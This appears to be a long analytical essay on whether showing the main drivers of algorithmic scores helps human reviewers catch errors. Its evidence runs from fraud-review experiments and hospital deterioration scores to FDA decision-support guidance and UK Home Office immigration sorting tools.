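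Recalculating the 2021 results as if 15% of the payments had been fraudulent removes the second effect. If the analysts' rates of catching fraud and blocking good payments stay the same, accuracy becomes 77% with data only, 72% with the score and between 78% and 80% with the drivers. Data only is then no longer the most accurate screen, but the score alone is still the least accurate. So either the analysts used the score differently in the two experiments or chance played a part. Chance is plausible because the 2021 stages without drivers had only 200 payments each, and the fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only at the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.10.

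The 2022 result is better evidence on whether the score helps, because that experiment was larger and closer to real work. Neither experiment found that showing the drivers significantly improved decisions compared with showing the score alone.

### What the random lists show

When analysts saw random inputs presented as drivers, PDR was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone and slightly better than with TreeSHAP. If knowing what really drove the score had helped analysts, PDR should have been better with the real drivers than with the random ones. Including the random drivers let the researchers tell whether any benefit came from the drivers themselves or just from having something extra to think about.

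Analysts rated the quality of the information much lower on screens with sham lists than on screens with no list, even though they still had the same data and score. Real drivers made them more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also gave LIME's screen the highest ratings for information quality. A company that chose a screen by asking its analysts would probably have picked LIME, which had the worst PDR.

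Reviewers can also become more confident in a prediction when the drivers they see match their own beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports this effect in a field experiment where counsellors at a public employment agency saw drivers produced by SHAP.

Analysts were faster with random inputs than with TreeSHAP, the first list they saw, only because of the time added for escalations. Without it, they spent about 49 seconds on a payment with random inputs and 48 with TreeSHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, as a reason for the faster times, that analysts had become better at ignoring lists by the time they saw the random ones, which came last. But given the times without escalations, analysts do not seem to have skipped the random lists.

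### Three analysts and a fixed order

The fixed order makes other results harder to interpret too. Analysts approved 72% of payments on the first screen and about 86% on the last two. The screens may have caused this, or the analysts may have become more lenient over time. One design listed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is the crossover trial, in which researchers randomize the order of the screens for each participant. With only three participants, randomizing the order would still have given limited protection against this problem.

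The order may also have affected the most worrying figures in the table. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with real drivers. Each screen had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the difference could be due to chance, but the experiment cannot rule out that drivers made analysts miss more fraud. PDR is also noisy, because one large fraud can cost as much as many small ones, so a real difference of one percentage point could easily have gone undetected.

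The three analysts were all the staff the retailer's software provider had available for this work, so the researchers couldn't simply recruit more. They also couldn't test whether less experienced analysts would benefit more from the drivers.

Both experiments covered only payments with scores in the uncertain middle range. Drivers might be more useful when a score is extreme and wrong, because a reviewer could then look for the faulty input. The retailer's analysts rarely see payments with extreme scores, since the software usually approves or rejects them automatically, but a child-protection screener sees the full range of scores.

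### Larger reviews find small gains

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference, but this comparison is indirect because experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and participants.

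*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, gives a more direct comparison of AI advice alone and AI advice with an explanation. Its main comparison includes 7,706 people. The explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw one would do better than about 54% of those who didn't. Explanations that listed drivers or the importance of inputs had a similar effect, 0.11 standard deviations.

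Even these small gains may be overestimates. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not significant, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, which would rule out both fraud experiments. The analysis measured only accuracy, so it cannot show whether the gain is worth the extra time. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of research on how design affects users' trust, cites evidence from other studies that explanations can slow people down.

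Few of these experiments involve people doing their own jobs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed one of the exceptions in the wider literature, a dataset of expert dermatologists, who were also no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

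### When an explanation is more likely to help

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives reviewers information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because in the second task they contained hardly any information that people lacked. Explanations may also add little in fraud review. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as experienced analysts, so a list of drivers would mostly repeat what the analysts have already noticed.

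*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations gave participants new information. Participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If an organisation makes drivers optional, its reviewers may therefore not open them, particularly if acting on them could reduce their rewards.

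The effort of checking also matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in a hard task, where reading them saved people a lot of work, but not in easier ones. The fraud analysts' lists did not save them such work, because they still had to find the details elsewhere on the screen.

An explanation can also make people follow advice more often without helping them recognise when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made medical students more accurate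 when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Reviewers may need feedback to learn when to trust a list of drivers. The fraud analysts normally received periodic reports on their mistakes, but got none during the experiment. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. When people were given explanations but not told the right answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did an estimated 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

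### Field trials still test only the score

Recent field trials have not isolated the effect of drivers. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a trial in Northampton County that, like Grimon and Mills's, randomised access to the score alone. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

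A retailer could run the missing trial more easily than a child-protection agency could. It could show the drivers for a random selection of payments, hide them for the rest, and quickly gather thousands of decisions. Cardholders' disputes would later reveal many of the frauds that analysts had approved. The retailer would find it harder to count the legitimate payments that analysts had blocked, because a customer whose payment fails may shop elsewhere.

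## Hospital risk scores: whether clinicians catch a wrong one

In the largest experiment on whether explanations help clinicians resist a faulty model, the explanations hardly helped. This counts against the strongest argument for showing drivers, which is that a reviewer who can see what produced a score will notice when it is wrong, whether because of a mistaken record or because the model relied on something irrelevant. Hospitals should be a good place for this to work, because clinicians are highly trained, can usually open the patient's records and can often repeat a measurement.

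### What a nurse sees

Epic Systems' electronic health record software includes a score called the Deterioration Index. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted it since 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Every 15 minutes, a logistic regression turns 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die.

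According to Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients*, the score appears with a colour code on the nurses' summary report, and staff can add it as a column in their patient list. In UNC Health's *Deterioration Index Score Champion Feature Julie Andrade* (2022), Andrade, a nurse, says that when the score rises, she looks at the patient's data, makes a more focused assessment, and may then page a doctor or consult a rapid response nurse. The hospital chose Andrade as a "champion" of the score, so this is probably a favourable account.

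Neither hospital mentions a list of main drivers. The nurse has the underlying records but has to work out which of them moved the score. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* points out that Epic also keeps the model's details private. By contrast, the formula for the National Early Warning Score, a British alternative, is public.

Hospital risk scores are routinely wrong. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 sends an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then meet and go through a checklist. The hospital chose 65 because precision and recall were both about 20% at that level, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. About one in five flagged patients had the kind of deterioration the hospital was trying to predict, and the alerts caught about one in five of the patients who had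 it.

A score like this may still save lives. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the score, the death rate among patients scoring above 60 fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The hospitals also changed how staff responded to the score, and other improvements over the same period could have contributed. The result does not show whether staff recognised wrong scores.

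### Why a wrong score can have sensible drivers

Suppose a hospital starts showing the main drivers of a deterioration score. Three patients each score 70, and the screen lists the same drivers for all of them: a breathing rate of 38, a heart rate of 125 and low blood oxygen. The first patient has worsening pneumonia. The second is breathing normally, but somebody typed 38 instead of 18. The third has just walked back from the bathroom and will recover after a few minutes' rest.

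The nurse can't tell from the list which patient is which, but it does give a reason to count the patient's breaths again, which takes a minute and would reveal the typing error. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns developers that the main contributors to a model's correct and incorrect predictions may be the same. A reviewer who looks only for strange drivers will therefore miss many wrong scores.

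Drivers are even less likely to help when a score is wrongly low. If a hospital sends alerts only for scores of 65 or above, clinicians have no reason to open the list of drivers for a patient who scores 30. The score may also be wrong because nobody ordered a test, in which case the model might assume a normal result. That result would contribute little to the score, so it would not appear in a short list of drivers.

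### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

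Some predictions came from a model the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models they had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports.

The explanations were heatmaps that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used most. The accurate model's heatmaps highlighted relevant areas of the lungs, while those for the model that relied on age highlighted features such as low bone density, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician could in principle see that the model was basing a lung diagnosis on the patient's bones.

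McKnight's Senior Living gives the change in accuracy for every combination, from which the other figures in this table follow.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the improvement was not statistically significant. If the heatmaps had helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one, the gap between clinicians' performance with the two models should have narrowed, but it only went from 14.2 points without heatmaps to 13.5 with them.

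These were written cases, so clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and they might catch more of the errors in a real hospital. The explanations were also heatmaps, which show which parts of an image influenced the model but not what about those parts mattered. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice the coloured bones, link them to bone density and then to age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A list of drivers could have put "age: 84" at the top.

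A list would be easier to read, but it wouldn't necessarily make a wrong score easier to reject. Older people do get pneumonia more often, so a clinician might accept age as a sensible driver without realising that the model was using almost nothing else. The size of age's contribution would matter more than its presence on the list. Jabbour's results show that clinicians can be given evidence of a fault and still follow the model, but they don't show that a list would fail.

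More recent research on medical images has not found a large benefit either. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

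*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin doses, came closer to testing a list. In ten cases it shuffled the contributions among the inputs without telling the doctors. Because the shuffling made the list wrong but left the recommended dose unchanged, the study can show whether doctors accept any list that looks official, but not whether a correct list helps them notice a bad dose. A test of error detection would have to put a mistake in the record or the model and then explain the resulting score faithfully.

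### When people can see the whole formula

A series of experiments on apartment prices paired a faithful explanation with a wrong prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 members of the public online and asked most of them to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people also saw the model's prediction and its weights, while others saw the same prediction without the weights.

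The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It did not adjust for how many bathrooms an apartment of that kind would normally have. The researchers used this weakness to invent an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made the model's price far too high.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't, even though one weight, "$350,000 per bathroom", could have alerted them to the problem. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble the rest of the country, gave the same result. Seeing a short formula helped people predict the model's output but did not help them correct it.

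In the third experiment, people instead estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights were then no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated prices, whether or not they saw the weights. Seeing the weights was still a disadvantage without the warning, but that disadvantage essentially disappeared with it.

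Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the apartment was odd because the model's numbers overloaded them with information. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. But people had about as much trouble with the mistakes when the formula had two inputs as when it had eight, and overload ought to be worse with eight. Alternatively, seeing the calculation may have made the price look justified. A warning would help in that case too, by giving people a reason to doubt the price.

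These participants were not experts, and they saw general weights instead of contributions to one prediction. A list of drivers, which nobody in these experiments saw, might have worked better than the formula. With a typical one-bathroom apartment as the baseline, the list would have shown "three bathrooms: +$700,000" at the top, drawing attention to the right input.

The researchers recommend asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. This may not keep judgements independent among reviewers who use a score every day. In a pilot study, people who had already seen the two-input formula applied to other apartments gave estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's, even before they saw its prediction.

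### How intensive-care doctors used a list of drivers

Experts in intensive care reacted differently when they saw a list. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians an AI tool that recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool sorted patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

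Every clinician treated four patients from past hospital records. They had no AI advice for the first, a written recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third. The chart listed the five variables that contributed most to the patient's group and showed how far each was from average. For the fourth patient, a chart compared five possible treatments.

With the SHAP chart, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than with the text alone. They also said it made them more confident in their own decision. But they made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases with every version, compared with 33% for clinicians who had no AI advice. With 24 decisions per version, that difference is about two decisions. The fixed order could explain part of the higher ratings, since clinicians had more practice with the tool by the time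 they saw the chart.

Sivaraman and colleagues listened to clinicians think aloud and found four ways they responded to the advice. Seven ignored it throughout. Three either followed it completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, for instance by agreeing to the fluids but not the vasopressors, or by giving the fluids first and waiting a couple of hours. A hospital that recorded only whether clinicians followed or overrode the advice would miss most of these differences.

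The chart sometimes showed that the model's reasoning differed from a clinician's. One doctor had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart. The chart instead listed a change in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the doctor spent extra effort trying to understand why. Another doctor rejected the advice after failing to see why low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors.

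The chart showed why the software had put the patient in a particular group, but not why that group should receive fluids, so it could not have resolved that doctor's question. Rejecting the recommendation on those grounds might be right or wrong. An explanation that covers only one step of a calculation should at least be labelled as partial, or clinicians may judge the whole recommendation by it.

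Clinicians also found faults unrelated to the chart. The model's middle dose of fluids was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to a leg raise. Like the Allegheny staff who overrode miscalculated scores without seeing any drivers, they relied on knowledge that the model lacked. The study couldn't measure how often they were right, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. The researchers had also deliberately chosen cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice.

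### The American rule on independent review

American law gives software companies a reason to show clinicians how a recommendation came about. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many kinds of medical software as medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions and meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement instead of replacing it. The fourth criterion is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

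The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. It is not binding, but it sets out what the agency expects under the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the inputs and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the model. It should also describe the data they used, so that clinicians can judge whether the data included patients similar to their own. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

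A list of drivers would meet only part of the fourth criterion. In an FDA example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because clinicians cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations", which a list of drivers would fix. But the software also does not adequately disclose its inputs or give enough detail about the data behind it.

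The FDA does not consider software for time-critical decisions to meet the fourth criterion, whatever list of drivers it shows, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The agency also expects clinicians to over-rely on software more when they have to act quickly. Its examples of regulated devices include software that sends an alarm for sepsis and software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

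Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so the boundary is not entirely clear. In one example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but the FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Stanford tested its deterioration score on events 6 to 18 hours ahead, which suggests that such alerts would be regulated.

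The fourth criterion is that a clinician has the opportunity to review a recommendation, but the experiments suggest that this may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could review the heatmaps and still lost about nine points of accuracy to the biased model. A product that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a device, so clinicians may have to catch faults that the regulator might otherwise have looked for. Showing them the drivers is a weak substitute for the regulator's scrutiny, although withholding the drivers would make their review even harder.

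The FDA's request to point out unexpected values has better support, at least from the apartment experiments. In the invented hospital, the screen could show "breathing rate 38, previous three readings 16 to 18" and let the nurse open each reading to see its time and source. The nurse would then know what to check first, though the jump could be a real decline in the patient rather than a typing error. The software would have to reserve such warnings for large and unusual changes, because older early-warning systems already produce so many alerts that staff tire of them.

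The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. A useful test would plant wrong readings in simulated records and count how many clinicians find them when shown the score alone, the score with its drivers, or the score with its drivers and a warning. It should also include correct but alarming readings, so that clinicians can't do well by distrusting every high score.

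## Tools that only sort the work: immigration cases and radiology queues

The Deterioration Index at least shows the nurse a number. Many tools that sort work show only a place in a list or a coloured label. Organisations that run these tools often give no reason for a case's place because they believe the tool decides nothing and a person will look at the case anyway. British immigration caseworkers and American radiologists both work from software-sorted lists, but this belief fits the radiologists' lists much better.

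### Visa applications rated red, amber and green

Until August 2020, Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny they needed. Caseworkers had to spend longer on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

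The tool automatically rated an application red if the applicant's nationality was on the Home Office's list of "suspect" nationalities. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other inputs to produce a red or amber rating. The Home Office never revealed how the tool weighed those inputs.

The tool's legality depended on whether it only sorted cases. British equality law lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which covered only a "more rigorous examination". The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, went to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that a red rating made caseworkers give more weight to evidence against the applicant, so the tool was helping to decide cases. In 2017, the government's inspector of borders and immigration had called the tool a "de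 facto decision-making tool".

The gap in approval rates doesn't prove that the ratings influenced caseworkers, since a tool that was very good at finding weak applications would also produce a large gap. The extra step for approvals is stronger evidence of influence, because it made approving an application harder than refusing it.

The list of suspect nationalities could also reinforce itself. A nationality could join the list if it had many "adverse events", such as visa overstays, and refused applications counted as adverse events too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that caseworkers receive 1,000 equally good applications from each of two nationalities, one rated red and the other green, and that the colour alone causes the difference in approval rates. They would refuse about 514 of the red-rated applications and 5 of the green-rated ones. Those refusals would then help keep the red-rated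 nationality on the list.

A stated reason would have helped the caseworker here. Someone who sees only "red" may assume the software found a problem in the application. They would know from "red: nationality on the risk list" that the rating reflects nothing in the applicant's own documents.

The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but promised in a letter to Foxglove to stop using it, and did so days later. It promised to redesign the process by the end of October 2020 and to ignore nationality in the meantime.

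### What an IPIC caseworker sees

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), selects people who are already subject to immigration control and recommends next steps for officials to consider. The campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year requesting documents about IPIC under freedom-of-information law, reports in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that the tool's recommendations feed into decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure and access to services.

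The Home Office described how the tool works to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces both freedom-of-information and data protection law. The account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) amounts to five steps:

1. A "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, starting from the widest possible pool.
2. Managers narrow the results to suit their operational priorities.
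3. The caseworker receives a prioritised list, with a recommended action to consider for each case.
4. The caseworker accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.
5. If the caseworker accepts, the action still doesn't happen until staff enter it in the main casework system.

Privacy International found that managers can filter by ten criteria, including location, and that the tool also allows filtering by nationality.

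The Home Office has redacted parts of the user guides, so outsiders can't tell whether the screen also shows the rule that selected a case. The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", which means that people wrote its rules and no model learned them from past cases. The software could therefore easily list the conditions that a case met, such as "no open appeal" and "travel document on file", without SHAP or any other attribution method. Publishing the rules might help people evade them, as the Home Office argues, but it could show them to its own caseworkers without publishing them.

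Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports, based on the disclosed manuals, that the screen requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but lets them accept one without giving a reason. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without examining them, because it is less work.

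Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting a quarter of them would take an extra half-hour, while accepting all of them would take no extra time. Entering an accepted action in the casework system also takes time, but the caseworker would have to do that even if software hadn't suggested the action.

The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are inappropriate. It also says that a person reviews every recommendation before a decision affects an irregular migrant. These safeguards are relevant, but the published record does not show whether caseworkers rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office could support its case much better by publishing how often staff reject recommendations and how long they spend on each.

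Asking for reasons only when staff disagree is sensible because developers can learn from a rejection that a rule is selecting the wrong people. Allegheny County also made supervisors write down why they were overriding a "mandatory" score, and caseworkers in the visa process had to justify approving red applications. But the records then contain only the arguments against the software, so a manager who looks at an acceptance can't tell whether the caseworker agreed after reading the file or just clicked the button. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whichever answer the caseworker gave, would make both answers require the same effort and take much less time than asking every time.

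### A harm score that sets a minimum period

The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) goes further than sorting by recommending whether a person on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a device they carry. The Home Office makes some people on immigration bail wear the tags, and officials review every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that people with the carried device must submit biometric information several times a day. Officials used the tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

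The tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag before they can move to the other device. According to Privacy International, the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. The group argues that the harm score is a decision made entirely by software. If its description is right, this is hard to dispute, because the score determines how long someone must wear a tag, not just the order in which officials review cases.

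Showing the main drivers could help the reviewer here. Privacy International says that an unpublished policy seems to treat any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail, and that the tool uses this to assess compliance. A reviewer who saw only a recommendation to continue tagging might assume the person had tried to disappear. If the screen listed "tag out of contact for nine hours" and linked to the entry, the reviewer could check whether the battery had died.

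The Home Office did not carry out a separate data protection assessment for the EMRT. It relied on the one for IPIC because it considered that the two tools did similar things, although IPIC finds cases and the EMRT sets the length of a restriction.

### The complaint and the regulator's response

Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. Besides the screen design, it objected to the amount of sensitive data the tools use, which may include health records and criminal convictions. It also said that people whose cases went through IPIC received no information about the tool, while people wearing tags received uneven and incomplete information. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also claims that the human review is so weak that some decisions may legally count as solely automated.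 The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tools, or at least to bring them within the law.

The ICO had already considered part of this question in its November 2024 decision, when it accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, involved no profiling, and only recommended which case a caseworker should take next. But the case was about whether the Home Office could keep its redactions. The ICO read the withheld material and considered both sides' arguments, and in its decision it mentioned no evidence about how caseworkers use the tool in practice. The requester even said that the Home Office itself considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people.

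Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating the new complaint. The ICO does not appear to have published a finding. In November 2026 it reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, Helios, a watchlist that officers use at the border. Users could not correct wrong records in Helios, and the Home Office had given them no proper way to report errors. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* says that a temporary reporting system began in October 2025 and led to the removal of about 5,000 incorrect records by March 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* reports that when journalists asked about the ICO's wider work, a spokesperson said only that it was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration.

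The Home Office's position hasn't changed. A Guardian article carried by Magzter reports the government's view that IPIC saves effort by prioritising work and that a human is responsible for each decision. The article puts the number of asylum seekers facing removal action at about 41,000. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that in October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group criticised IPIC and other Home Office tools for their secrecy, and that the ministry replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

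### Radiology software that may not point

Radiologists read scans from a worklist. Triage software analyses each new scan for an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves a suspicious scan up the list or alerts a specialist. A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, defines this category of software. The software can notify clinicians that a scan needs prompt review, but it does not mark any location in the original image or remove scans from the queue. The hospital's normal process remains the default for every patient. The FDA created this category in 2018, when it authorised a Viz.ai app that detects signs of a blocked brain artery and alerts a stroke specialist.

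The radiologist therefore usually knows what the software suspects but not where in the image it found it. The location is the part of the software's reason that would be quickest to check.

The restriction probably exists because pointing at a finding would turn a sorting tool into a diagnostic one. Software that marks suspicious areas falls under a separate regulation, and its developers have to show that it makes doctors' readings more accurate. Developers of triage software have to show that it sorts scans effectively, which they can do largely by running it on past scans. If triage software could also mark the suspected bleed, it would influence the diagnosis without having passed the harder test. The restriction also encourages radiologists to search the whole image, which matters because a doctor who has found one abnormality may stop looking for others.

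Moving a scan up a long list can save a lot of time. In 2018, Mohammad Arbabshirani and colleagues reported on three months of using sorting software at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. The software upgraded 94 of 347 routine head scans to urgent, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of the 94. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for the routine ones. The researchers did not assign scans to the two groups at random, but chance is very unlikely to explain an eight-hour difference.

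The savings are smaller where radiologists already work through the list quickly. O'Neill and colleagues (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) described a busy teaching hospital that introduced similar software in three stages. Neither pop-up alerts nor flags on the worklist reduced waiting times. Radiologists read suspected bleeds sooner only when the hospital used the flags to reorder the list. Those scans then waited about 12 minutes, compared with 15.5 for other scans. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes in a randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area.

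Reordering scans shortens the wait for some patients by lengthening it for others, because the hospital has the same number of radiologists. Suppose five scans arrive together and each takes ten minutes to read. They wait 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, for a total of 100. If the software moves the last scan to the front, that patient waits 40 minutes less and the other four each wait ten minutes more, so the total is still 100. This is a good trade if only the promoted scan shows a bleed. But if the second scan also shows a bleed and the software misses it, that patient now waits 20 minutes instead of 10.

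Ivo Baltruschat and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2021 computer simulation of a chest X-ray worklist. Prioritising scans cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from about 80 minutes to 36. But the longest wait for that condition rose by several hours, because the software sometimes missed a case and left it at the back of the queue. Limiting how long any scan could wait removed most of the increase.

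The American rule keeps the normal process as the default, so a radiologist will eventually read every scan. But unflagged scans can still be delayed when the software moves others ahead of them.

### A case that drops though nothing about it changed

A case's place in a queue is also harder to explain than its score, because one case can move up only if another moves down. In an invented example, a team has five cases, A to E, and time for three this week. New records about D and E arrive overnight, before anyone has opened a case.

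| Case | Score on Monday | Place on Monday | Score on Tuesday | Place on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 74 | 2 |
| C | 61 | 3 | 61 | 5 |
| D | 55 | 4 | 68 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 65 | 4 |

On Monday the team planned to deal with C this week, but by Tuesday it no longer did, even though nothing about C had changed. If the screen listed the main drivers of C's score against a fixed baseline, the list would be the same on both days. It would correctly explain the score of 61 but not why C dropped in the queue.

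A manager could change C's place again without changing any score. If the manager filters the list to one region and A and B live elsewhere, the order becomes D, E, C, and the team now has time for C. IPIC works partly this way, since managers refine the results to suit operational demands. A caseworker may therefore see a particular case because of a filter that has nothing to do with how serious the case is.

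A useful explanation of C's place would compare it with D, the last case the team will reach. The screen could show that C is seven points below the cut-off and that D and E overtook it after new records arrived. This is much like comparing a refused borrower with people who barely passed, except that the pass mark here can change every day. The comparison works for staff, who can open all five files. The person in case C has no right to learn what arrived in D's file, so their explanation could give only the cut-off and the drivers of their own score.

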